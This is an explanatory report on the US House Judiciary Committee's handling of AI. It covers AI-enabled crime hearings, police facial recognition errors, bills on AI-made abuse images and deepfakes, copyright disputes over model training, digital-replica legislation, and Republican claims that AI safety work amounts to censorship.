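# The US House Judiciary Committee on AI: copyright, crime, liability and alleged censorship

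## The committee's powers over AI, and its work on AI crime

In the US House of Representatives, the Committee on the Judiciary writes federal law on copyright and patents, crime, the courts, antitrust and immigration. It also oversees the Department of Justice, which prosecutes federal crimes. The House created the committee in 1813, and the House Judiciary Committee Democrats, on their *Press Releases* site, call it the second-oldest standing committee in Congress.

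No single House committee has jurisdiction over all AI legislation. The House refers bills to committees according to their legal subject. The Judiciary Committee handles proposals about training models on copyrighted books, adding offenses to the federal criminal code, and changing who can sue whom in federal court. The Committee on Energy and Commerce handles consumer protection, data privacy, telecommunications and much of energy policy, while the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology handles federal research and technical standards. Congress can often regulate the same conduct through more than one statute, so a drafter's choice of which statute to amend may affect which committee receives the bill.

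### How bills and inquiries move

After a member introduces a bill, the Speaker refers it to the committee or committees that handle its subject. Most bills go no further. A committee's chairman chooses which bills get a hearing, where witnesses testify, and which get a markup, where members amend the bill and vote on sending it to the full House. House leaders then decide whether it gets a floor vote. The Senate has to pass the same text before the president can sign it.

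The committee can report a bill within days when it wants to. Mark Harris, a North Carolina Republican who sits on the committee, introduced the Child Predators Accountability Act on 15 December 2025 to widen two federal statutes on producing child pornography. According to Congress Docket's *Child Predators Accountability Act*, the committee reported the bill three days later and the House passed it on 12 January 2026. Harris thanked the committee on the House floor for its unanimous support in markup, according to the Congressional Record. The bill reached the Senate the day after the House passed it, and Congress Docket lists no later action.

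The committee also investigates. Its chairman can send a document request, which is a letter asking for records. The recipient has no legal duty to answer, but many companies do because a subpoena may follow. A subpoena is a binding order to hand over records or testify. The chairman may issue one under House and committee rules, and the House can vote to hold anyone who defies it in contempt. The minority party can also send letters, but it cannot issue subpoenas on its own.

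### Who runs the committee

Republicans have held the majority since January 2023, with Jim Jordan of Ohio as chairman. Jamie Raskin of Maryland is the ranking member, the senior Democrat. Two subcommittees have handled most of the AI work. In 2025 Andy Biggs of Arizona chaired the Subcommittee on Crime and Federal Government Surveillance, with Lucy McBath of Georgia as ranking member. Darrell Issa of California chaired the subcommittee on courts, intellectual property and the internet, with Hank Johnson of Georgia as ranking member.

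In 2025 the committee added "Artificial Intelligence" to the name of Issa's panel, making it the Subcommittee on Courts, Intellectual Property, Artificial Intelligence, and the Internet. The full name appeared by 18 September of that year at the top of the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), a hearing transcript. The new name made Judiciary's role in AI policy more visible, but it took no jurisdiction from Energy and Commerce, because House rules divide subjects among the committees regardless of what subcommittees are called.

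Democrats will take control of the House, and with it the power to subpoena, on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). They won at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 in the November 2026 elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 13 November, Raskin asked his colleagues to back him for committee chairman, but the party had not yet chosen anyone (Zimmermann, 2026, *Raskin asks colleagues to back him for House Judiciary Committee chairman*).

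Whoever chairs the committee next may have to share responsibility for AI with another panel. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat in line to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some Democrats due to lead committees were trying to stop such a panel, which could reduce their own committees' jurisdiction.

### Police facial recognition

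The committee has examined how both police and criminals use AI. In July 2021, when Democrats controlled the House, its crime subcommittee held a hearing on police use of facial recognition. Robert Williams, a Black man from the Detroit area, said police arrested him in 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches after software wrongly matched his driver's license photograph to footage from a shop. Gretta Goodwin of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, testified that most federal agencies whose officers used outside facial recognition systems did not track which ones they used.

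Detroit police later made the same kind of mistake with Porcha Woodruff, a nursing student. McBath told her story four years after the Williams hearing, at a hearing transcribed in the House Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Exploitation* (2025). A facial recognition tool had matched Woodruff's picture to a surveillance image of a carjacking suspect. Officers came to her door while she was getting her two children ready for school. Although she was eight months pregnant and they had not been looking for a visibly pregnant woman, they handcuffed her, held her for 11 hours and charged her. Prosecutors dropped the case a month later.

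McBath added that Detroit police reportedly ran 129 facial recognition searches in 2020, all of them on Black people, and that 95.6 percent of their searches the following year targeted Black people. This disparity in who gets searched is a separate problem from the software's higher error rate on Black faces, though each makes the other worse. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) said he knew of no clear court ruling that such use violates equal protection, and he thought the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches and seizures, might not apply either. He called the matter a policy question for legislators, from city councils up to Congress. The ACLU wants police to stop using the technology.

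McBath credited Detroit with new rules that cases like Woodruff's had helped bring about, and said many cities and states had set their own limits. Andrew Bowne, who teaches AI law at George Washington University and has worked as an Air Force prosecutor, said he did not see federal regulators setting rigorous testing standards across the board.

### The 2025 hearing on AI-enabled crime

The crime subcommittee met on 16 July 2025 for "Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Exploitation: A New Era of Risk", which Biggs thought was the first hearing of its kind. Woodruff's arrest was a secondary topic at the ninety-minute hearing. Five of the subcommittee's twelve members attended, along with Raskin, and Brad Knott of North Carolina said he wished more had come.

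Bowne and Venzke testified alongside two people from industry: Zara Perumal, a founder of the threat intelligence company Overwatch Data, and Ari Redbord of TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency for police and banks. Perumal explained how fraudsters use AI to get past identity checks. They generate a photograph of a person who does not exist, put it on a high-quality fake ID, and, if the business asks for a video call, swap the invented face onto their own. Once they pass the check, they can use the false identity in later crimes too. Biggs described a Colorado mother who heard what sounded like her daughter pleading for help and wired $1,000 to scammers in Mexico, who had cloned the voice from a short clip online.

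Biggs said in his opening statement that reports of scams using generative AI rose 456 percent from May 2024 to May 2025. Redbord said the figure came from Chainabuse, a public reporting site that TRM Labs runs. Reports to one website can rise because more people hear of it or because victims become quicker to suspect AI, and TRM sells the kind of tool for which the figure suggests a need. The figure is decent evidence that AI fraud was growing fast, but it doesn't reliably show how much there was. Redbord told Knott that AI was not yet dominating criminal activity. When asked how far off autonomous criminal behavior was, Bowne said it had arrived.

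The witnesses wanted different things from Congress:

- Bowne proposed new offenses for malicious uses of AI, especially deepfakes and child abuse images, and longer sentences where AI widens the harm or makes a crime more expensive to investigate. He also raised safety and transparency requirements.
- Redbord asked for dedicated funding, so that every federal agent would have tracing and media authentication tools and the training to use them.
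- Perumal wanted public education and an easier way for small companies to share technology with investigators.
- Venzke mostly wanted restraint. He warned against laws that would make platforms search users' messages or weaken encryption, and against a federal moratorium on state AI laws. A moratorium would put state rules on deepfakes at risk, he said, because it was unclear whether the proposed exemptions covered them.

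Biggs repeatedly raised a case that these proposals did not cover, asking what a public figure could do if someone maliciously made a perfect deepfake of them saying something vile. Venzke answered that defamation law applies to AI as it does to anything else, but that the First Amendment gives special protection to commentary on politicians. He counted a Republican National Committee deepfake of President Biden announcing a draft as commentary. Bowne thought wire fraud law would cover a deepfake made to steal money, but that other harmful uses might not be covered. The NO FAKES Act, a bill to create a federal right over one's own voice and likeness, is one attempt to cover such cases.

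The committee's later work includes a closer match to Perumal's request. Kevin Kiley of California ended his questions by suggesting that the committee could support partnerships between police and technology companies. On 15 July 2026 the committee voted 24–0 for a bill of that type, according to Ripon Advance's *Lee's bipartisan Safe Cloud Storage Act advances to House for action* (2026). The Safe Cloud Storage Act, by Laurel Lee of Florida, would limit the liability of approved vendors that store child abuse evidence for investigators or run forensic tools on it. Without such protection, a company holding those files has reason to worry about its own liability.

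### AI-made child sexual abuse material

Federal law already forbids child sexual abuse material (CSAM) made with AI. According to *The ENFORCE Act* (2025), an explainer by Thorn, a child safety nonprofit that supports the bill, prosecutors use the child pornography statutes if an image depicts a real child, whether or not AI altered it. If AI generated the whole image and no real child appears in it, they use obscenity law, which can carry quite different penalties.

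The split goes back to *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on images that only appear to show a minor. Its earlier decisions had let Congress ban child pornography, obscene or not, because making it injures a child. The Court reasoned that this justification is missing when no child takes part, and that the First Amendment then protects the image unless it is obscene. Congress responded in 2003 with a statute against obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, which covers drawings and computer images and does not require that the child exist. Obscenity is harder to prove because a jury generally has to find that the work appeals to a prurient interest in sex, is patently offensive and lacks serious value.

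Two House bills would address the gap in different ways. Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican who is not on the committee, introduced H.R. 1283 in February 2025, and the House referred it to the Judiciary Committee. The bill, the U.S. Congress' *Protecting Our Children in an AI World Act of 2025* (2025), would amend the criminal code to prohibit child pornography produced with AI. Bowne told the crime subcommittee that the bill would bring AI-generated material under the main child pornography statute, but that the amended law would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. His caution is reasonable, because a ban that covers wholly invented children and has no obscenity test looks much like the one the Supreme Court struck down in 2002. Its defenders would have to show that realistic AI images do some harm the justices did not consider.

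The ENFORCE Act avoids most of that risk by keeping both routes and evening out the consequences of a charge or conviction. According to Thorn, people who use AI to make abuse material would face a presumption of detention before trial, mandatory registration as sex offenders and supervised release after prison, whichever statute the prosecutor chose. Prosecutors could bring charges at any time. The bill would also make clear that producing AI-altered images of a real child is a crime even if the maker never meant to share them, and it would restrict the handling of AI-made images in court as the law already does for authentic ones.

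Ann Wagner of Missouri introduced the House version on 1 August 2025. Its sponsors include two Judiciary members, Republican Jeff Van Drew and Democrat Steve Cohen. The *ENFORCE Act* page on wtfvote.us, a legislative tracker, shows no step after the referral to Judiciary. The Senate unanimously passed its own version on 16 December 2025, according to Senator Cornyn's office. That version has since been held "at the desk" in the House, according to wtfvote.us, meaning the Speaker has not referred it to a committee and could put it directly to a vote.

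Two days after the Senate vote, Judiciary reported both Harris's bill and the James T. Woods Act, a package that creates new offenses for exploiting children online and widens reporting duties. Congress Docket's *James T. Woods Act* records that the House passed the package on 12 January 2026 and that it then went to the Senate. Lack of interest in the subject therefore does not explain the wait.

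### Intimate deepfakes

The House Energy and Commerce Committee, not Judiciary, handled the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the main federal law on AI-made sexual images of real people. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including deepfakes, and requires social media sites to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's notice. The House passed it 409–2, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump's Desk*, and it became law in May 2025. The bill placed the new crime in the Communications Act, which is under Energy and Commerce's jurisdiction, and gave the Federal Trade Commission the job of enforcing the removal rule. Judiciary's jurisdiction is therefore far more secure over the criminal code than over crimes in other statutes.

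The DEFIANCE Act would instead let victims sue. The House version went to Judiciary because it expands a right to sue in federal court that Congress created in 2022 for real intimate images, as PolicySoup's *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* shows. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a summary of the official texts, gives the terms. A victim could sue anyone who knowingly made or shared a sexually explicit deepfake, asked for one and received it, or kept one intending to share it. The defendant must have known that the victim did not consent, or recklessly ignored the question, and labeling the image as fake would be no defense. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if there is a link to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. A victim could instead claim actual losses plus whatever the defendant earned. Victims would have ten years to sue from discovering the image or turning 18, whichever is later.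 Courts could let them use a pseudonym and order the images deleted.

Supporters and critics disagree about whether the bill exposes platforms to lawsuits. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, argued against an earlier version in 2024, saying that companies trying in good faith to remove deepfakes could face a flood of lawsuits. Lee, who sponsors the House bill with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York, rejects that reading of the current text. She said in remarks carried by ArcaMax that the bill gives no cause of action against a tech company and doesn't change Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what users post. The bill's knowledge requirement supports her reading for platforms that only host content. It would protect a company less if the company's own tool made the image at a user's request, since a court would have to decide who "made" it.

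The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 13 January 2026, during an uproar over sexualized AI images on Elon Musk's platform X, as Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026) reported. Lee said that month that she was very optimistic that Judiciary and then the full House would consider it. Ten months later Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her exist online, returned to the Capitol to ask for a vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). As of 2 December the House was still holding the Senate bill at the desk.

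Only Jordan or Speaker Mike Johnson can now move the DEFIANCE Act forward. Jordan could schedule a markup of the House version, or Johnson could call a vote on the Senate's. The campaign group Fight for the Future directs its appeal, *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, to Johnson. If neither acts before this Congress ends, the bill will expire and its sponsors will have to start again in January. The same thing happened to a version the Senate passed in 2024, which never got a House vote.

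### Prosecutors, visas and antitrust

The committee oversees the Justice Department, but no department official testified at the 2025 crime hearing. Members instead heard about federal prosecutions from Redbord, a former prosecutor. He pointed to a complaint by the US Attorney's Office in Washington to seize $225 million from a network of "pig-butchering" scams, in which con artists win victims' trust before stealing their savings. When Knott asked whether overzealous prosecution could stifle American companies, Redbord agreed that it could and urged prosecutors to target criminals rather than the lawful services they use.

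Issa told his subcommittee in September 2025 that the full committee would have to work across party lines on visas for AI researchers, to attract and keep "the best and the brightest". He noted that the subject was outside his subcommittee's jurisdiction. It belongs to the immigration subcommittee. That subcommittee's press releases from late October and early November 2026, on the House Judiciary Committee Republicans' site, are about cities and states that limit cooperation with immigration enforcement.

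In 2026, AI companies asked for antitrust relief so that they could cooperate on safety. Competition law restricts agreements among rivals, and a lasting exemption would require an act of Congress, with the bill going to the Judiciary Committee. The committee's Republicans recently published a report on the Sports Broadcasting Act, which lets sports leagues sell television rights jointly, under the subtitle "A Special-Interest Antitrust Exemption Gone Awry". Although the report is about sports, its subtitle suggests that Jordan's Republican members have little appetite for industry exemptions. From January, a Democratic majority will be responsible for considering any AI exemption.

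## Copyright, AI-assisted inventions and digital replicas

AI raises three questions in intellectual property law: whether a developer needs permission to train a model on copyrighted work, whether anyone can own what a person makes with AI, and whether people own their voice and likeness. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, raised all three on 17 May 2023, at the first hearing in a three-part series by Issa's subcommittee (House Judiciary Committee, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, 2023). Lieu asked what would happen if he built a music generator by downloading every Taylor Swift song without paying her.

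Sy Damle, a copyright lawyer and former general counsel of the US Copyright Office, said the training would be fair use if the model only extracted unprotected facts from the songs. He said a new song in Swift's style would not infringe, because copyright has never covered style, and that copying her voice might break some other law but not copyright law. He also said Lieu might not be able to copyright the result, since the Copyright Office was refusing to protect work generated by AI alone.

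### Training on copyrighted work

Copyright owners have the exclusive right to copy their work, and training a model involves copying. A developer therefore needs permission unless the copying is fair use. Courts decide whether it is case by case, using four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of the work was copied, and the effect on its market.

Damle and Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that training generally qualifies. Callison-Burch explained that developers first "pretrain" a model on text or images crawled from the web, most of them copyrighted. In 2023 developers used roughly a trillion words for a language model and hundreds of millions of images for an image generator. The model learns grammar, facts and visual concepts, and developers then use a much smaller dataset to adapt it to a narrower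 job, such as spotting cancers in mammograms. He compared training to a teenager learning to sing from Swift's records, who can infringe only when she releases an album. Lance Gooden, a Texas Republican, replied that he was "not real worried about a middle school child taking over the music industry".

The other three witnesses wanted licensing. Ashley Irwin, president of the Society of Composers and Lyricists, asked for consent, credit and compensation. Dan Navarro, a songwriter and voice actor, and Jeffrey Sedlik, a photographer, asked for much the same.

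Damle's fair use argument is strongest on the purpose of the copying. He relied on the Google Books litigation, in which a court let Google scan entire books because the public could search them but see only snippets. A model that writes songs is harder to defend than a search tool, because its songs can serve the same purpose as the ones it was trained on. The day after the hearing, the Supreme Court made that defense harder still by holding in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* that a commercial use with much the same purpose as the original generally needs some further justification.

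The nature of the work favors the artists, because copyright protects creative work more strongly than factual work. Sedlik granted that images are data, but said his photographs are more than facts because they are his own depiction of them. The amount taken also counts against developers, since Damle agreed that they have to download whole songs. Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, further argued that creative works are the "heart" of AI, but the legal test concerns how much of the song a developer took, not how much the model owes to songs. Copying whole works also didn't defeat Google's fair use defense.

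Whether AI training is fair use depends largely on market harm. Sedlik said stock photo agencies already sold licenses for AI training, and that unlicensed copying usurped their market. His argument is partly circular, because a developer owes a fee only if the training is not fair use. An unpaid fee therefore can't prove that the training is not fair use. Irwin warned that AI music would dilute the market for human music. His argument avoids this problem, but it needs evidence of lost income, and he gave no figures.

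The creators also disagreed about how to collect payment. Irwin pointed to music's collective licensing bodies, which already use identification numbers to track songs and pay royalties. Navarro opposed compulsory licenses because he wanted to be able to refuse, though he could accept a blanket license with an opt-out. Sedlik rejected any system that made artists opt out. Callison-Burch thought per-use royalties were unworkable because nobody can tell how much of a model's output is due to Stephen King and how much to a random Reddit user. He said dividing the money by volume would pay everyone two cents.

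When Damle said that machines need billions of works because they learn less efficiently than people, Issa answered that a bad student still has to pay for his books. He suggested that fees could benefit the copyright industry as a whole if nobody could trace them to individual artists.

Callison-Burch said a developer could have one model write a trillion words, which nobody would own under current rules, and train a second model on those words alone. That would make licensing less useful. But the first model would still have learned from copyrighted work, so a court would have to decide whether the same copyright problem applies to the second.

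The Supreme Court has not yet ruled on AI training, and the early decisions depend on the facts of each case. In June 2025, a federal judge in San Francisco held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. The ruling on pirated copies led to a $1.5 billion settlement. That same month, another judge there ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had too little evidence of market harm. Earlier that year, a Delaware judge had ruled against Ross Intelligence, which copied a competitor's legal summaries to build its own search tool.

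### Bills on training data

Artists can't sue over copying they don't know about, and in 2023 even committee members were unsure what AI training datasets contained. Adam Schiff, then a California congressman, cited a *Washington Post* analysis of what he called ChatGPT's training sources, 11 percent of which came from arts and entertainment. Callison-Burch had already told the hearing that the newspaper examined a widely used dataset, which may not have been the one used to train ChatGPT.

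In April 2024 Schiff introduced the Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act. Anyone who built or significantly altered a training dataset would have to send the Copyright Office a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted works in it, with a web address if the dataset was public. The notice would be due at least 30 days before the AI system reached consumers, or within 30 days of the law taking effect for systems already on the market. The office would publish the notices in a database and could fine violators $5,000 or more, with no stated maximum.

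The bill would not have required anyone to get permission or pay, but it would still have been hard to comply with, because copyright is automatic and covers almost every page on the web. The House referred it to the Judiciary Committee, where it expired in January 2025 without a markup. Schiff, by then a senator, revived the idea as the CLEAR Act in February 2026 with Senator John Curtis of Utah.

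The TRAIN Act avoids the cataloging problem by making the copyright owner act first. An owner who believed in good faith that a developer had used their work could ask a federal court clerk for a subpoena requiring the developer to hand over records showing whether it had. If the developer refused, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise. Peter Welch of Vermont wrote the Senate bill. Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a House version in January 2026.

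Sedlik asked Congress for a smaller change that might help as much, dropping the intent requirement from the law against removing copyright information from image files. Photographers embed their name and terms in these files, and websites routinely strip this information out, which is illegal only if the person removing it means to assist or conceal infringement.

### Who owns work made with AI

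US law requires a human author for a copyright and a human inventor for a patent. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, challenged both rules by naming his AI systems as author and inventor. Federal appeals courts ruled against him on patents in 2022 and on copyright in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear either case. The rulings leave open how much a person has to contribute to a work or invention made with AI.

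At the 2023 hearing, Damle agreed with the Copyright Office's refusal to protect the output of a simple prompt, but called this an extreme case. He said most users would go back and forth with the model as a photographer adjusts a camera. Sedlik disliked the comparison because a photographer controls the framing, light, focus and moment, and he said typing an instruction is nothing like that.

The subcommittee discussed the subject again on 10 April 2024, at a hearing transcribed in the House Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2024). Issa doubted that purely AI-generated work existed, because someone has to tell the system what they want. His example was a music video in which AI put Billy Joel's face, at three different ages, onto actors. He feared that refusing protection to anything AI helped produce could dismantle the system behind American innovation,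 and he wanted the committee to be "forward leaning" in protecting such work.

Hank Johnson and Jerrold Nadler, then the committee's senior Democrat, were more cautious. Both praised the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office for starting with guidance. Nadler said that copyright protects only the human part of a work and that the Copyright Office asks applicants to identify the rest. He also wanted to know how either agency would catch an applicant who lied about what AI had contributed.

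The two agencies have since taken different approaches. In January 2025 the Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not give a user enough control to count as an author, although people can hold copyright in what they add, select or rearrange. It saw no need for legislation. In November 2025 the patent office withdrew its February 2024 guidance, which had required a significant human contribution under a test designed for joint inventors. It now treats AI as a tool and asks whether a person conceived the invention, which is closer to what Issa wanted.

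In 2023, Issa also worried that someone might generate trillions of songs or designs and then claim that every later artist had copied them. The threat is weaker in copyright than he suggested, because a person who independently writes the same song does not infringe. It is more serious for patents, where independent invention is not a defense.

### A right to one's voice and likeness

Copyright protects a recording of a voice but not the voice itself. Protection against imitation comes mostly from state "right of publicity" laws, which vary widely. At the 2023 hearing, Moran played a computer-generated song that seemed to be by Drake and the Weeknd. He said it had been streamed more than half a million times on Spotify before it was removed. The two sides came closer to agreement on this than on any other subject at the hearing. Damle called copyright too blunt an instrument for the problem,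 and Callison-Burch said he was in "absolute agreement" with the artists that the law should stop such imitation.

The subcommittee continued its series in Los Angeles on 2 February 2024 with a hearing on identity. The country singer Lainey Wilson described how distressing it is to lose control of one's voice and image. Jennifer Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, supported protection but warned Congress against letting people sign away their identity permanently. For instance, a young performer might sell the rights to a record label and then have no say over a digital double.

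Her warning applied directly to the No AI FRAUD Act, which María Elvira Salazar, a Florida Republican, and Dean had introduced the month before. That bill would have made voice and likeness freely transferable property. It expired without a markup, and its sponsors moved to the NO FAKES Act, which began as a Senate draft in October 2023. The 2026 bill is the fourth version in about three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) gives the text as introduced in May, before the Senate committee amended it. The bill had sixteen Senate sponsors, eight from each party.

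| | No AI FRAUD Act (2024) | NO FAKES Act (2026, as introduced) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Property in one's voice and likeness, which the owner can sell | Property right over digital replicas, which a living person can license but not sell |
| Length | Life plus 10 years, then until two years pass without commercial use | Life plus 10 years, renewable every 5 years if in public use, up to 70 years after death |
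| Platforms | No takedown procedure; liability for knowingly helping to spread a fake | Removal after notice; sites built on user uploads must also remove later copies that match |
| Damages | At least $5,000 per violation, or $50,000 for offering a cloning service | In the 2025 version, $5,000 per work for an individual and up to $750,000 per work for a platform |
| Exceptions | A First Amendment defense, which courts would weigh against the owner's interest | News, documentary, commentary, satire, parody and fleeting use, but not for sexually explicit replicas |

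NO FAKES would cover everyone, famous or not. A license from a living adult could last at most 10 years and would have to describe the intended uses. A license for a minor would need a court's approval, could last at most 5 years and would end when the minor turns 18. Agreements under a union contract that addresses replicas would be exempt from those limits. Companies that make general AI tools would not be liable unless they designed or marketed the tool mainly to imitate specific people without permission.

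These limits address much of Rothman's concern, but Meredith Rose of Public Knowledge, a digital rights group, sees a way around them. S&P Global quotes her example of a photo app that acquires rights to its users' likenesses and then sells itself to Amazon. The time limit would restrict how long Amazon could use them. Few people read an app's terms, so the protection from the description of uses would depend on how vague a description courts accept.

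Critics focus mostly on free speech. Katharine Trendacosta of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, argues that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship without targeting the real privacy harms (Trendacosta (2026), in *Tell Congress*). The sponsors reply that it protects speech. Rep. Salazar's office says the bill preserves legitimate research and First Amendment rights, and its exceptions for news and parody are broad on paper.

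The takedown system weakens the exceptions in practice. Under the bill, a platform that promptly removes a video after a complaint is safe from a suit. If it leaves the video up because it looks like parody, it risks damages if a court disagrees. Removal is therefore safer even when the complaint is wrong, so the protection the exceptions give depends heavily on how easily a user can get a video restored. Chris Mohr, president of the Software and Information Industry Association, told Issa's subcommittee in June 2026 that the bill was too rigid on this point. His group supports a federal right, but he also complained that the bill would not set a national standard because it would replace state laws only for expressive works. IPWatchdog's *House IP Subcommittee, Witnesses Urge Action on Site Blocking Mechanism, NO FAKES* (2026) reports his testimony.

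The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the NO FAKES Act on 18 June 2026 (McDermott, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*). Three Republicans, Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt, raised First Amendment concerns. On 30 September, Cruz alone blocked Marsha Blackburn's attempt to pass the bill on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). BillTrack50 lists no House action after the bill's referral to the Judiciary Committee on 20 May.

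### The Copyright Office and Shira Perlmutter

The Copyright Office, part of the Library of Congress, advises Congress on the laws this committee writes. Under Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, it published a three-part report on AI. The part on digital replicas, published in July 2024, called for a federal law on them. The part on ownership set out the human-authorship position described above.

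The part on training came out in draft on 9 May 2025. It concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not. It found that developers had the weakest claim to fair use when they made commercial use of vast numbers of works to produce competing material, especially if they had obtained the works illegally. It recommended letting the licensing market develop before Congress intervened. The draft also accepted the theory of market dilution that Irwin had put to the subcommittee.

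President Trump's administration dismissed Perlmutter the next day, two days after dismissing the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden. Joe Morelle of New York, a Democratic sponsor of NO FAKES who is not on the Judiciary Committee, called Perlmutter's firing a power grab and linked it to the report. The timing supports him, but the administration dismissed Hayden before the draft came out, so the White House may have wanted control of the library regardless of the report.

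Perlmutter sued, arguing that only a lawfully appointed Librarian could remove her and that Trump's choice of acting Librarian was invalid. A trial judge refused to reinstate her while the case continued, but an appeals court voted two to one in September 2025 to do so. The administration went to the Supreme Court, which in January 2026 put off a decision until it had ruled in two other cases about the president's power to fire officials. Perlmutter was still Register on 12 May 2026, when she testified at a Senate oversight hearing (Donaldson, 2026, *Can Congress Fill the Cox v. Sony-Sized Hole in Copyright Law?*).

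### Issa's record as chairman

Issa opened the 2023 hearing by predicting that Congress might for once act without overreacting. His subcommittee held at least four more hearings that dealt with AI, including one on state AI laws in September 2025. By the last of them, on 30 June 2026, the committee had not marked up any of the House bills on training data or digital replicas.

The June hearing covered AI replicas and online piracy. Sean Astin, president of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, said its members had almost no way to protect themselves from AI imitation. Bhamati Viswanathan, a law professor, suggested that Congress regulate replicas and encourage AI companies to reach payment agreements with creators. Much of the rest of the hearing concerned court orders to block foreign pirate sites. Issa ended by promising, "NO FAKES is going to move under my watch." Robertson (2026) reports in *Issa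 commits to US Judiciary votes on deepfake, anti-piracy legislation* that Issa wanted the replica and piracy bills through the full committee before the end of the term.

Issa can call hearings, but Jordan decides what the full committee marks up. Legis1 reported that at the June hearing Jordan and Raskin both spoke of protecting creative industries without unnecessarily hindering AI. Waiting for the courts to rule on training, as Damle recommended, is also a defensible policy. Waiting is harder to defend on likeness, where witnesses from both sides had asked for a law since 2023.

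In 2024 the committee approved Issa's own copyright bill, the Pro Codes Act, which would let private standards bodies keep their copyright in building and safety codes that governments adopt as law. The bill fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed on the House floor. Issa's subcommittee held another hearing on the subject in April 2026 (House Judiciary Committee, *Protecting U.S. Leadership in Codes Development and Enhancing Public Access*, 2026). His promise on NO FAKES expires when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

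## The charge that AI safety work is censorship

Jordan was investigating whether the Biden administration had pushed AI companies to suppress lawful speech. The charge is that officials cited bias, misinformation and safety to make developers build models that would keep some lawful opinions, especially conservative ones, from Americans. If officials used threats to do this, they violated the First Amendment, which forbids the government from using private companies to silence people.

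People on both sides use "censorship" for four things that the law treats differently:

- Government coercion, where an official threatens a company with legal or financial harm unless it suppresses lawful speech. The First Amendment forbids this.
- Government persuasion, where an official asks, argues or criticizes without a threat. This is lawful even if the company does what the official wants.
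- Public funding of research, such as a grant to study misinformation or build a tool that detects it. An agency may generally choose which research to support.
- A company's own choices about what its model will say or refuse to say. The First Amendment doesn't restrict these and may protect them. The Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that platforms express themselves when they choose which posts to show, but it has not decided whether that reasoning covers AI models.

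In February 2024, Google's Gemini model generated images of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google said it had tuned the model to show a range of people but had failed to allow for cases where that made no sense. Conservatives took this as proof of political bias, but no evidence has emerged that a government official asked for the tuning.

AI safety work also includes much that has little to do with opinion, such as testing whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon. Jordan's charge is about bias and misinformation, so even if he proved all of it, the case for these other tests would stand.

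### How courts separate threats from persuasion

*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for young people. The commission could not ban books, but it reminded distributors in its notices that it recommended obscenity prosecutions, and police officers visited to ask what they had done about the list. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though the commission only asked for cooperation in the notices.

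The Supreme Court unanimously applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's insurance regulator, offered to be lenient with Lloyd's of London over unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The ACLU represented the NRA, though it does not share the NRA's position on guns. The test is whether a reasonable person would take an official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider the official's wording, tone and power over the recipient, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

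*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month later, is harder for Jordan to use. Two states and five social media users said that federal officials had coerced platforms into removing posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court ruled 6–3 that they could not sue, because they had not shown that a particular official had caused a particular platform to restrict them and was likely to do so again. Platforms had begun removing such posts before the officials got involved, and often used their own judgment afterward. The majority did not decide whether the officials had coerced the platforms. A congressional committee can subpoena messages that private plaintiffs never see, so Jordan's inquiry could in principle supply the kind of evidence that *Murthy* lacked.

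### The FTC, the science grants and the 2024 reports

In July 2023 news broke that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating OpenAI. The agency had sent the company a 20-page demand for records about its use of personal data and about ChatGPT's false or disparaging statements about real people. Lina Khan, the FTC's chair, was testifying before the Judiciary Committee that day. Dan Bishop, a North Carolina Republican, asked what authority she had, since libel and defamation are matters of state law. Khan replied that the agency did not focus on defamation. She said it was looking for substantial injury to people, and that misusing their private information could count as deception.

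Bishop had a point, because the FTC had the power to sue OpenAI and was asking how the company controlled its model's output. The justices in *Vullo* were worried about that sort of relationship. But a false claim about a private person is not a political viewpoint, and the FTC demanded records rather than changes to the model. It brought no case against OpenAI while Khan ran the agency.

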